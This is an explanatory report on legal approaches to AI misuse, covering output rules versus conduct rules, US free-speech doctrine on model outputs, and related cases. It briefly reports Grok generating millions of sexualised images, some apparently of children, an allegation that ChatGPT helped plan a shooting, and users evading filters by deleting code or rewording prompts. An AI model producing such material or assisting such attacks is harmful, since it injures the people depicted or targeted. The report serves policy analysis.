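# Conduct-based versus content-based approaches to curbing AI misuse

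## The two approaches and how to tell them apart

AI misuse is the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm. Common examples are using synthetic voices for fraud, fabricating sexual images of real people, and getting help to make weapons. Governments and companies try to curb misuse mainly through content-based approaches, which restrict what a model may generate, and conduct-based approaches, which penalise what people do with the output. The United States uses both, sometimes for the same harm. The dispute over these rules there is partly constitutional, because either kind can restrict speech.

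### Where a rule can apply

Suppose someone copies a young man's voice from a video he posted online, then uses it to call his grandmother and say he is in jail and needs bail. She sends $5,000. A rule could apply when the voice is generated, by barring the tool from imitating a real person without consent. It could make the call itself illegal, even if the grandmother hangs up. It could apply when the money moves, for example by requiring her bank to hold an unusual transfer. Or it could apply only after the loss, and determine who goes to prison and who pays her back.

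An output rule applies because of what a model generates, while a conduct rule applies because of what a person does with the output, such as publishing it or using it to defraud or threaten someone. The ban on imitating voices is an output rule, and it would apply even if the caller never phoned anyone. Fraud law is a conduct rule, and it applies equally to a caller who imitates a voice without AI.

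Provider liability is the legal responsibility of a company that makes a model or tool available for what its users generate or do. It determines who answers for a breach, whether the rule covers outputs or conduct. Minnesota's legislature applied it to an output in 2026 with a law on nudification, which means altering or generating a realistic image so that an identifiable person appears nude or sexually exposed. The law bars AI products from generating such images, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, in *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). The US Federal Trade Commission applied it to what customers might go on to do in its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. That order has since been set aside.

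xAI, the company behind the Grok model, is suing over the Minnesota law, and part of its complaint is about who should be liable. MPR News (2026) quotes the company as accepting that the state "likely has a compelling interest" in stopping individuals who make and share nudes of others without consent. Its objection is that the statute "punishes AI platforms for assisting" them, and in doing so reaches a good deal of lawful expression.

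### The misuse chain and its trade-off

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, divide the path from intention to harm into three steps, which they call the misuse chain. Somebody first needs the AI and non-AI capabilities to carry out the misuse. The misuse then causes harm, for example by exposing people to false content. Afterwards, others respond to the harm. An intervention can therefore modify capabilities, mitigate harm or respond to harm.

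Besides a voice model, the caller needed a recording of the grandson, the grandmother's number and an account to receive the money. A filter on the voice tool modifies the AI capability, and identity checks on new bank accounts modify a non-AI one. Call screening and a delay on the transfer mitigate the harm, while prosecution and refunds respond to it. Output rules work on capabilities, whereas conduct rules mostly work at the response step. However, fear of punishment may stop some people before they start, and the law can punish an attempt that hurt nobody.

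Some measures aimed at capabilities restrict very little. A provider can keep a log of who generated which clip, or put an inaudible watermark in the audio. The fraud is still possible but easier to trace, and so to punish. A legal duty to keep such logs would fall between the two approaches, since it would apply to the provider when the clip is generated and help enforce conduct rules later.

Nearly every attempt to stop misuse also hinders legitimate use. The voice filter will at some point refuse a film dubber, or a patient who wants a copy of her own voice before surgery. Anderljung and Hazell call this the misuse-use trade-off and suggest estimating it as the product of two ratios:

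- value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on the misuses caught ÷ average effect on the uses caught)

Multiplied out, this is the harm prevented divided by the legitimate value lost. A measure does more good than damage when the product exceeds 1, leaving aside what it costs to run. (One sentence of the paper gives the targetedness ratio upside down; the equation has it the right way up.)

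In a hypothetical example, a voice tool produces a million clips a month. A hundred of them are used in scams, with an average loss of $2,000, and each of the others is worth about $1 to the person who made it. The value ratio is therefore $200,000 to about $1 million, or 0.2. A filter blocks 60% of the scam clips and, by mistake, 1% of the rest. Half of the blocked scammers succeed with another tool, while the blocked legitimate users lose the full value of their clips. The targetedness ratio is (60% ÷ 1%) × 0.5, or 30, and the product of the two ratios is 6: the filter prevents about $60,000 of harm for $10,000 of lost use. Because misuse is so rare, the filter still blocks some 10,000 legitimate clips to catch 60 scam clips.

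The verdict is sensitive to the assumed numbers. If 95% of the blocked scammers switch tools, rather than half, the product falls to 0.6. It also falls to 0.6 if the filter wrongly blocks 10% of legitimate clips rather than 1%. Real detectors can be much worse than the invented one. Anderljung and Hazell cite a 2023 OpenAI classifier that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, a ratio of just under 3. A voice filter with that ratio would do more harm than good in this example.

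Measures later in the chain tend to be better targeted, because whoever applies them knows more. A question about the best ways to hack a particular network could come from a burglar or from the network's own security staff, and the model usually has no way to tell. A prosecutor looking at a completed intrusion does. Anderljung and Hazell therefore generally prefer to act late, but they name three conditions that favour restricting capabilities all the same:

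- Measures at the other steps do not work well enough. States limit the spread of nuclear weapons because nobody can reliably defend against one, and retaliation is a terrible remedy.
- The harm is large. It may outweigh the benefits of the tool, as with DeepNude, an application built to undress people in photographs. Or it may be so severe in absolute terms that even a useful tool needs safeguards, as with drug-discovery software that can also design poisons.
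- A targeted restriction exists, one that leaves legitimate use mostly alone.

The choice between the two approaches is a matter of degree, and Anderljung and Hazell recommend different measures for different harms. They favour controlled access and output filters for software that predicts toxins. They expect most of the benefit against phishing emails, which look much like marketing emails, to come from better screening of incoming email.

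### Why a conduct rule can still be "content-based"

In American constitutional law, "content-based" has a narrower meaning that is easy to confuse with the one used in this report. A law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its subject or message, whether the law is addressed to a model or to a person. A rule against publishing sexual deepfakes is a conduct rule, since it applies only once a person publishes one. It is also a content-based law, since a court has to look at what the picture shows to decide whether the defendant broke it.

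State courts have already reasoned this way about genuine intimate photographs. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Action for Disclosure of Intimate Images* (2022) counted five states whose highest courts had heard free-speech challenges to laws against sharing such images without consent. All five courts upheld the laws. Four of them (in Indiana, Minnesota, Texas and Vermont) treated the law as content-based, or potentially so, and applied the strictest constitutional test, which few laws pass. Careful drafting helped these four laws pass it. Each required the person sharing the image to be at fault about the missing consent, ranging from negligence in Indiana and Minnesota to actual knowledge in Vermont. Several exempted disclosures to the police or on matters of public concern, or covered only images that the person shown could reasonably expect to stay private. A content-based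 law can therefore be constitutional. The reasoning should carry over in part to deepfakes, though a fabricated image does not disclose a private fact as a stolen photograph does.

A legislature also cannot avoid the problem by describing speech as conduct. Colorado defended its ban on conversion therapy for minors as a regulation of treatment. A counsellor whose only method was conversation challenged the ban as it applied to her, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for her 8–1 in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). The Court accepted that the law might regulate conduct in other cases, such as those involving physical interventions, but found that in her case it regulated what she could say, even though Colorado called it treatment.

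The classification decides which test a court applies. Under strict scrutiny, the law must serve a compelling interest by the least speech-restrictive means. Under intermediate scrutiny, it must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* describes strict scrutiny as very difficult to satisfy in practice and intermediate scrutiny as leaving the government more leeway. Content-based laws normally face strict scrutiny. Laws that mainly regulate non-expressive conduct and burden speech only incidentally sometimes face intermediate scrutiny and sometimes a weaker test, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). A few kinds of speech have almost no protection. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Free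 Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) lists obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement and speech integral to criminal conduct, which a state may generally prohibit if it has any rational basis. The caller's lies to the grandmother are fraud, so the Constitution does little to prevent a state from punishing them. A ban on generating imitated voices would also cover parody, so the government would have to prove much more to defend it.

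### Sorting real rules

The table sorts selected rules by what triggers them and who is liable. A host is a service, such as a social network, where users publish. Two rows come from the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 federal law on intimate images described in the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The row on fake reviews draws on DeepLearning.AI's essay *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*, and the row on election deepfakes draws on Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*.

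| Rule | Trigger | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota's nudification law (2026) | Output: the product generates a nudified image | Provider |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, criminal offence | Act: publishing an intimate image or deepfake without consent | User |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal duty | Act: publication, once the person depicted gives notice; 48 hours to remove | Host |
| Federal civil action for intimate images (2022) | Act: disclosing the image without consent | User |
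| Federal Trade Commission's ban on fake reviews | Act: passing off fake reviews as real | User |
| California's AB 2655 on election deepfakes (no longer in force) | Act: posting the deepfake | Host |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (1986) | Act: entering a computer system without authority | User |
| Fair Credit Billing Act (1974) | Harm: an unauthorised charge | Card issuer |
| A provider's own usage policy | Output and act | User, who loses access |

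The duties on hosts combine both approaches. They apply when a person publishes something, but they require the host to examine content and take it down. The Fair Credit Billing Act is even harder to classify, because the card issuer neither built the tool nor committed the fraud. Anderljung and Hazell point out that card companies have a reason to invest in security because cardholders can dispute any unauthorised charge above $50. The Act would not obviously help the grandmother, who made her payment herself.

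Usage policies are private contracts, so unlike everything else in the table, they are not subject to the First Amendment, which limits government. A provider can refuse to generate nudity, satire or anything else, even where no legislature could impose the same restriction. Providers usually combine filters on outputs with penalties for conduct. According to xAI's complaint against Minnesota, quoted in Columbia Gorge News, the company suspended over 50,000 accounts in 2026 and made over 70,000 reports, which led to at least 244 arrests.

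### The case for conduct rules alone

The argument that conduct rules are enough, and that output rules are unnecessary, rests on five premises:

1. AI models are general-purpose tools, and their makers cannot guarantee that nobody will use them for harm.
2. Existing law already covers the harms.
3. Output rules burden lawful users.
4. Misusers can switch to another tool.
5. Punishment deters enough of them.

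The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), compares models with web browsers, calculators and word processors. He argues that if the makers of such tools were held responsible for harmful uses, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could produce them. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), compares models with hammers, since the law punishes whoever hurts someone with a hammer but has no special regime for how hammers are made. The hammer comparison best fits open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter outside the developer's control. It fits less well when a model runs on the provider's own servers, because the provider can see every request, whereas a hammer maker can't see how its hammers are used.

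*Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026), from the American free-speech organisation FIRE, lists fraud, forgery, defamation, discrimination and election interference as wrongs that the law already covers whether or not the offender used AI. But existing law has had gaps. *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), notes that all 50 states had some protection against the sharing of intimate images, but that many had none against images made with software. Such gaps weaken the premise that existing law already covers AI misuse. They weaken the overall argument less, since the obvious fix is a better conduct rule, and FIRE accepts narrow new laws where real gaps exist.

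Fake reviews illustrate the burden on lawful users. A real customer who wants help writing up a product and a spammer who wants a thousand testimonials make the same request, and the DeepLearning.AI essay expresses doubt that a model could tell them apart. If the model refuses both, the honest customer loses that help, while the spammer may easily switch to another model. Anderljung and Hazell report, for example, that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image model, could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

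Unlike the other points, the claim about deterrence is an empirical claim about offenders. FIRE says that existing laws provide remedies and allow enforcement against bad actors. That may well be true even if the prospect of enforcement doesn't stop many of them. If deterrence is weak, the points about general-purpose tools, burdened users and switching still count against output rules, but they no longer show that conduct rules are enough.

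### The case for restricting outputs as well

Some harms are irreversible. Punishment and compensation cannot bring back the victims of a poisoning or make schoolchildren forget an image. When the harm is grave enough, a rule that applies only after the act comes too late, even if the police catch every offender. Anderljung and Hazell say that, for chemical weapons, sanctions would ideally come while the attacker is still planning. They also think it is worth reducing the number of people who can do the damage, even if some determined attackers get around the restriction.

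The police often catch nobody. The person who called the grandmother may live abroad and use a false number. If only one offender in a thousand serves a two-year sentence, the average is under eighteen hours per offender, which is a weak deterrent. Legislatures can lengthen the sentence, but the other 999 offenders would still go unpunished.

The scale of misuse also limits what courts can do. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites an estimate that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images, or roughly 270,000 a day, in the 11 days after a new editing feature appeared. Some 23,000 of them seemed to depict children. Not all of the images would have been unlawful to publish, but no court system could examine even a small fraction of them, while the company could have switched the feature off in an afternoon. xAI's own figures, which it offers as proof of diligence, come to about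 one arrest for every 290 reports, though the final rate may be higher because arrests lag behind reports. Spam filtering is a rough precedent for companies limiting misuse themselves. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if firms did not invest in blocking it.

However, a provider can enforce rules only on its own service, so this argument is strongest where a few companies control the capable tools and people can't download a free equivalent.

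Others doubt that regulating use is the lighter option. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* quotes a thesis that regulating only by use or risk sounds market-friendly but often ends up far broader in scope. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that, for the most advanced AI development, rules on models and rules on uses may each miss the most distinctive risks. It proposes regulating the large developers as companies, much as American law treats banks and insurers.

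### What would show that a rule works

Advocates of both approaches make claims about effects, and the same evidence would test either claim. That evidence starts with a measured outcome, such as the amount of money lost, the number of people defrauded, or the number of victims of published images. Counts of refusals, suspended accounts, removed pictures or arrests do not qualify, because they measure enforcement activity. A provider that suspends twice as many accounts may have become stricter, or may have twice as many offenders.

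Measuring a ban's effect also requires a comparison with places that didn't adopt one. If losses to voice fraud fall by 30% in the year after a state bans imitated voices, and by 25% in neighbouring states that did nothing, the ban can account for only the difference of five percentage points, and perhaps not all of it.

Displacement is the shift of misuse to another tool, place or method after a restriction. When it happens, total harm falls by less than the harm measured where the restriction applies. Fraudulent callers who lose one voice tool may move to an open-weight one or go back to text messages, and a study that counts only frauds committed with the restricted tool will miss the frauds they commit by other means. Studies of conduct rules also need to check for displacement, since a crackdown in one country can send callers to another.

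Changes in how often victims report a crime can hide a law's success or make a failed law look successful. Suppose 10,000 people suffer a fraud in a year and 10% report it, so the police record 1,000 cases. A new law is then introduced with a publicity campaign. The next year there are 8,000 victims, but 15% of them report the fraud, so the police record 1,200 cases. The official figures have risen by a fifth even though fraud has fallen by a fifth. A survey of a sample of the public would show the fall, because it would include fraud that victims didn't report.

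## Whether free-speech law protects what a model generates

A ban on generating something raises a First Amendment problem only if the Amendment protects what the model would have generated. If it does, a ban on generating imitated voices or instructions for making poison will usually face strict scrutiny. If it doesn't, the state needs little more than a rational reason for the ban. A middle position gives outputs some protection, but less than a newspaper article gets. American courts have not settled which position is right.

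Hardly anyone argues that a model has free-speech rights of its own. FIRE wrote in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that it knew of no litigant who had claimed this. The arguments for protection instead rely on the rights of users who speak with the help of a model, developers who shape what it generates, and users who read the result.

### Users as speakers

People's right to speak covers the tools they use to prepare what they say. If a generative model is such a tool, limiting what it can generate limits its users' speech. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, compare models with video cameras. Several federal appeals courts have recognised a right to film police officers in public. Filming is protected because the person filming may later show the footage to others, even though the camera has no rights and filming is not yet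 speaking. Volokh and colleagues think the same reasoning covers someone who uses a model to draft a letter or fill the gaps in an article.

In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib (2024) accepts that a model can be a useful tool for speech but denies that its answers are the user's speech. He argues that people usually prompt a model because they want something they haven't already thought of, so its answer is no more their speech than another person's answer would be.

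This objection is weaker once the user publishes the result. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a user who generates a video of Donald Trump kowtowing to Xi Jinping and posts it on TikTok. The video makes a political point, which the user presumably endorses by posting it. The philosopher Sarah Fisher, whose work Brown discusses, argues that the model settles so many details that the user is not the sole author. But people often express themselves with things they didn't compose, such as a printed placard or someone else's cartoon.

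A conduct rule against publishing political deepfakes applies when the user has the strongest claim to be speaking. An output rule applies earlier, when the user may not have decided whether to publish anything. Courts disagree about how much protection this earlier stage deserves. FIRE cites a Ninth Circuit decision that refused to distinguish between creating speech and the finished product. It also acknowledges a D.C. Circuit decision, *Price v. Garland* (2022), that gave the creation of speech less protection in some public places. An output rule that stops a satirist from generating a politician's voice burdens the satirist under either decision, but the state might face a less demanding test under *Price*.

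### Developers as editors

The argument from developers' rights relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. The majority wrote that a platform makes expressive choices when it decides which posts to show and how to arrange them, much as a newspaper editor does. In *AI + 1A*, written for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) extends this reasoning to AI companies. He argues that they too make editorial choices when they select training data, set training goals and decide what the model should refuse.

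Barthold's best example is Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 produced pictures of Asian Vikings and Black Nazis. The public blamed Google for the slant, and Google changed the model. Barthold takes the reaction as proof that people understand outputs as a company's expression. It does show that people think the company controls the outputs, but they can blame a company for its product without seeing the product as expression, as drivers do when they blame a carmaker for faulty brakes.

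Salib's main objection is that developers aren't trying to communicate anything in particular. The designer of the video game *Papers, Please*, in which the player checks passports for a totalitarian state, built the game to convey a message. The makers of a large language model, by contrast, want a system that can discuss almost anything. GPT-4 can describe how the western corn rootworm mates, though probably nobody at OpenAI has a view on the subject. Salib argues that training a model to be polite or harmless doesn't make its output the developer's speech, just as a mother who teaches her child to be kind isn't speaking when the child says she loves an aunt the mother can't stand.

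Barthold replies that an editor doesn't need a single message to be protected. In *Hurley* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the organisers of a Boston parade had a right to exclude an LGBT group, even though they had let in almost everyone else and hadn't edited the themes of the groups they let in. Barthold adds that Jackson Pollock didn't know where every drop of paint would land, and that nobody would deny protection to his paintings.

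The parade comparison works well for a company's decision about which subjects its model will discuss, but less well for billions of individual answers that no one at the company chose or saw. The editorial argument is therefore strongest against a law that orders a company to change its model's political slant, and weaker against a ban on instructions for making nerve gas, which most large developers already try to block. Brown raises a further doubt, because conduct counts as expressive only if it is meant to convey a message that an audience would recognise, and a user who meets a refusal may see no message in it.

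Volokh and colleagues favour protection but call developers' rights a hard question. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said on a NetCaucus (2026) panel in September that some of what developers do is expressive, but rejected the extreme answers on both sides.

Courts are just as divided about simpler algorithms. In 2024 the Third Circuit treated TikTok's recommendations as TikTok's own speech. But in August 2026 a federal court in San Jose protected platforms' decisions to block posts and not their decisions to recommend them, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticises the ruling.

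### Users as listeners

Volokh and colleagues think the best argument concerns readers. It has four premises:

1. The First Amendment protects receiving information as well as speaking.
2. The right to receive it does not depend on whether the source has rights.
3. A model's outputs give people information and ideas.
4. A law that blocks those outputs therefore burdens the people who want to read them.

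It is well established that the First Amendment protects people's right to receive speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court relied on the addressee's rights. The sender was abroad and may have had no First Amendment rights. Volokh and colleagues add that a state could not ban Aristotle's works, even though the dead have no constitutional rights.

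Barthold also relies on *Smith v. California* (1959), which concerned a Los Angeles bookseller convicted of stocking an obscene book. The city's ordinance imposed strict liability, so prosecutors did not have to prove knowledge, intent or carelessness. The Court reasoned that booksellers under such a law would stock only books they had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. An AI company liable for every forbidden output would have the same reason to block lawful outputs.

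The dispute is mainly about the second premise. Foreign propagandists may lack American rights, but they, like Aristotle, are people who meant to say something. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) compares a model's output with the crash of a falling tree, which is not a speaker even if someone hears it. On this view, listeners have a right to receive speech, but speech requires intention. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, similarly argued in a court brief that models generate text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose.

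Lyons (2026) replies in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that courts have never required a human author. He points to corporate speech, anonymous speech and a player's exchanges with characters in a video game. These examples don't quite prove his point, since people write corporate statements, unsigned pamphlets and video games. His argument from the reader's interests is stronger. A chatbot's explanation of a tenant's legal rights can help her understand her position whether or not anyone intended it.

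Nobody composes the readings on an air-quality monitor in a town square, but a law forbidding residents to see them would look like censorship. Free-speech protection therefore can't depend only on whether someone intended to say something. But few people would object to a law requiring the monitor to be accurate, whereas a law requiring newspapers to be accurate would seriously threaten the press. The example suggests that people can have a right to information from a machine, though a weaker one than their right to read a newspaper.

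### A ban on criticising the governor

Suppose a state bans chatbots from criticising its governor. Volokh and colleagues use a similar example, a law restricting AI output critical of the government. If AI output had no free-speech protection, the state would need only a rational basis for the ban, and it might say it was preventing false statements about officials. The ban could keep criticism from many voters even if newspapers were still free to print it. Barthold cites a 2025 poll in which 60% of Americans, and 74% of those under 30, said they used AI to find information.

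Salib denies that outputs are anyone's protected speech, but his position does not lead to this result, because he accepts that the First Amendment gives some protection to listening and to tools for speaking. Laws that burden either one usually face intermediate scrutiny or a weaker test. The ban should fail intermediate scrutiny, which requires a government interest unrelated to suppressing speech, because sparing the governor from criticism is not such an interest. The outcome is less certain under the weaker tests that Salib mentions, such as the one for restrictions on gathering information. So the example defeats the view that outputs have no protection, but not the view that they have less protection than human speech.

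*Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) gives the weaker view some support. American academics wanted to hear Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused to admit. The Supreme Court recognised their First Amendment interest in hearing him but ruled for the government. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Brown quotes, reads the case as requiring the state to justify any restriction that listeners object to. Barthold leaves it off his list of helpful precedents and calls it "a wash". But the government has unusually wide powers over immigration, so *Lamont* is probably the better guide to a law about chatbots.

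Salib discusses two articles from spring 2023 on the legal website Lawfare that take different views of how free-speech law applies to AI output. In one, Benjamin Wittes wrote that "we have created the first machines with First Amendment rights", a claim he asked readers to take seriously but not literally. He considered ChatGPT's output undeniably speech. In the other, Alan Rozenshtein asked whose rights were at stake and emphasised those of users, as both speakers and listeners. If the output itself is protected speech, a law against it restricts speech directly and faces the strictest tests. But if the right belongs to users, Salib thinks a court could treat the model as a tool or a source and apply a milder test. A later Lawfare article, *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (Volokh, 2024), takes the more protective view that the First Amendment likely covers AI output much as it covers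 human writing, with the usual exceptions for wrongs such as defamation.

The test a court applies could decide whether it upholds a safety law. Salib thinks a narrow ban on instructions for making VX, a nerve agent, might survive strict scrutiny. But he doubts it would be enough, because developers control their models imperfectly and users can often get around a refusal by rewording the request. He wants the law to add a buffer zone by imposing penalties even when a model helps someone make tear gas or rat poison. A court applying strict scrutiny could well find that buffer wider than necessary.

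A milder test would leave room for the buffer, but also for similar buffers in laws with other aims. A ban on false claims about voting, with a similar buffer, could cover a good deal of ordinary political argument. Such buffers also expose a law to overbreadth challenges, on the ground that it forbids too much protected speech.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first American court to consider whether free-speech law protects a model's output left the question undecided. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI platform. His mother sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025) describes the case to the US Senate and attaches the order that Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in central Florida issued on 21 May 2025.

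The defendants had asked Conway to dismiss the case. They argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because the chatbot's output was speech its users had a right to receive. She ruled on this argument in two steps.

First, she held that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights on their behalf. She compared it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young men the law barred from buying beer. This holding concerned who may raise the right in court and did not establish that users had a right to these outputs.

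Second, Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, though she did not hold that it wasn't. The defendants had compared the chatbot with video-game characters and with people on social media, but she thought they had not explained what made the cases alike. She also drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, in which Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful and should be removed. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like that than like an algorithm carrying out its owner's decision. As a result, the First Amendment defence failed for the time being, and most of the claims went ahead.

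In a blog post, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), law professor Eric Goldman calls the doubt about whether a chatbot's output is speech plainly wrong, because speech is words strung together. He also questions the defendants' strategy as Conway describes it. By relying on listeners' rights, they avoided saying whether they published the chatbot's words. They could then still argue, if sued for defamation, that they were not the publisher, but they gave up the claim that their own speech was at stake.

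FIRE urged Conway to allow an immediate appeal. TLPC had asked her not to dismiss the case before the parties could develop the facts. The case settled in January 2026 without a final answer, and an order from one district court does not bind other courts.

*Garcia* also did not concern misuse, since nobody was using the chatbot to harm someone else. In a newer lawsuit that does, a widow says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University shooting that killed her husband. She has told a federal court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification law could also force a ruling. As of early December 2026, no appellate court appears to have decided whether chatbot output is protected speech.

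### Model weights and code

A model's outputs are different from the source code and weights that produce them. Programmers write the source code, which is used to train and run the model. The weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone can read an output, and a programmer can read source code, but nobody could learn how to make a poison by reading the weights.

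American courts have protected code partly because people can understand it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which Lyons cites, a federal appeals court held that computer code can be speech because it often conveys information to human readers. The court still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the order targeted the program's function rather than the information it conveyed to other programmers.

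Someone might argue that free-speech law protects algorithms or outputs but not weights. Stuart Benjamin, a legal scholar whose work Salib discusses, argued in 2013 that search results can be their programmers' speech, because programmers who rank websites by the number of links to them are expressing a judgement about quality. But he conceded that an algorithm might stop reflecting human decisions about what to produce, in which case no person would be sending a message. Weights fit that description better than a ranking formula does, because nobody picks the individual numbers or can fully explain what they do. The argument from listeners' rights does not directly cover weights either, because people read a model's output rather than its weights.

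The best remaining argument for protection is that model weights are a tool for speech, like a printing press. FIRE quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's warning that if the state licenses printers, "it matters little whether authors are still free to write". A ban on sharing weights could similarly stop people from generating lawful text and images. But Salib argues that laws about tools for speech face milder tests than laws about speech itself.

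A rule on dangerous capabilities may therefore be easier to defend if it restricts the release of weights rather than particular answers. Suppose a state required developers, before publishing a model's weights, to check whether the model could help a novice make a nerve agent. The state would argue that it was regulating what the file can do, as in *Corley*. A developer would reply that the danger lies in what the model can explain, so the law still depends on content. That reply has some merit, and a court might accept it.

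The two kinds of rule also differ in what they block. A filter can block questions about nerve agents and leave the model available for other uses, while a ban on releasing the weights also stops people from downloading the model for translation or medical research. But a filter offers little protection once the weights are public, because users can remove it.

### How other legal systems ask the question

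Outside the United States, the main question is usually whether the state can justify a restriction, more than whether a machine can speak. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, through any media. Because this expressly includes receiving information, a chatbot user can invoke the right without first identifying a human speaker. Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, extends the American debate about AI outputs to this international right.

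A restriction on that freedom has to meet three conditions:

- **Legality.** The law must be clear enough for people to know what it forbids.
- **Legitimate aim.** It must protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
- **Necessity.** The restriction must be needed for that aim and proportionate to it, so a milder measure that worked as well would rule it out.

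The governor in the earlier example could claim to be protecting a reputation, which is a legitimate aim. The ban would still fail the necessity condition, because it covers true statements and honest opinions. A ban on imitating voices without consent is more likely to survive. It protects other people's rights, and the argument would be about whether a milder measure, such as a watermark, would prevent as much fraud. The same three conditions apply to output rules and conduct rules, so whether a rule is classed as one or the other matters less than in American law.

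Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights also protects the freedom to receive information. The legal scholar Marco Bassini, whom Brown quotes, sees no apparent reason to exclude AI-generated content. Brown points out that a right to information can also support regulation. If citizens need good information to govern themselves, a state might be entitled to make chatbots present several sides of a controversy, or to restrict the conspiracy theories they generate. American law leaves much less room for such rules. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised.

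The Covenant does not settle the matter in the two countries with the largest AI companies. The United States has ratified it, but on terms that keep people from relying on Article 19 directly in American courts. China signed it in 1998 and has not ratified it.

China has chosen broad output rules. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. They hold the provider responsible as the producer of the content its service generates. Forbidden content includes incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, and the promotion of terrorism, obscenity and harmful false information. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, adjust the model and report to the authorities. The Measures also cover conduct. A provider that finds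 someone using the service for illegal activity must warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep records and report the case.

The Chinese rules that cover the promotion of terrorism therefore also require providers to block much of the political criticism that an American state could not forbid. Barthold treats Chinese models as a warning about government control of AI outputs. The warning applies most clearly to laws that let officials decide which political claims a model may make. It applies much less to a narrow ban on instructions for nerve agents, as long as an independent court can strike the law down if the legislature broadens it.

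## When speech can be punished as part of a wrongful act

Even if American courts decide that a model's output deserves as much protection as a newspaper article, the state could still punish much of what people do with it. The First Amendment does not protect someone who uses words to swindle, threaten or recruit an accomplice. Many conduct rules on AI misuse target acts of this kind, which is the main reason they usually survive a free-speech challenge. But these exceptions to free-speech protection are narrow, and the state has to prove each element of the wrong. Text that a model has generated but nobody has yet used nearly always lacks at least one element.

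### Speech integral to a crime

The broadest exception comes from a dispute between a union of ice peddlers and an ice wholesaler in Kansas City in the late 1940s. About 160 of the city's 200 retail ice peddlers belonged to the union, which wanted the rest to join. It persuaded every wholesaler except the Empire Storage and Ice Company to stop selling to non-union peddlers. Union members then picketed Empire with placards that truthfully said it still sold to non-union peddlers. Unionised truck drivers refused to cross the picket line, and Empire's business fell by 85%. But the agreement the union wanted from Empire would have been a felony under Missouri's law against restraints of trade.

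In *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), the Supreme Court upheld an order against picketing Empire. The placards' sole immediate purpose was to make Empire commit a crime, so they were part of the offence even though they were true. Justice Hugo Black wrote that free speech does not cover words "used as an integral part of conduct in violation of a valid criminal statute". He added that states could otherwise hardly enforce conspiracy laws, since people conspire by talking and writing.

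The exception requires a crime that the state may validly punish and speech that helps to carry it out or bring it about. An AI output by itself does not meet the second requirement, and often there is no crime at all. Because truth is no defence, the exception can cover accurate AI-written text as well as fabrications. For example, an accurate summary of a company's security arrangements is integral to a burglary if one burglar sends it to another to plan the break-in.

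### Lies told for gain

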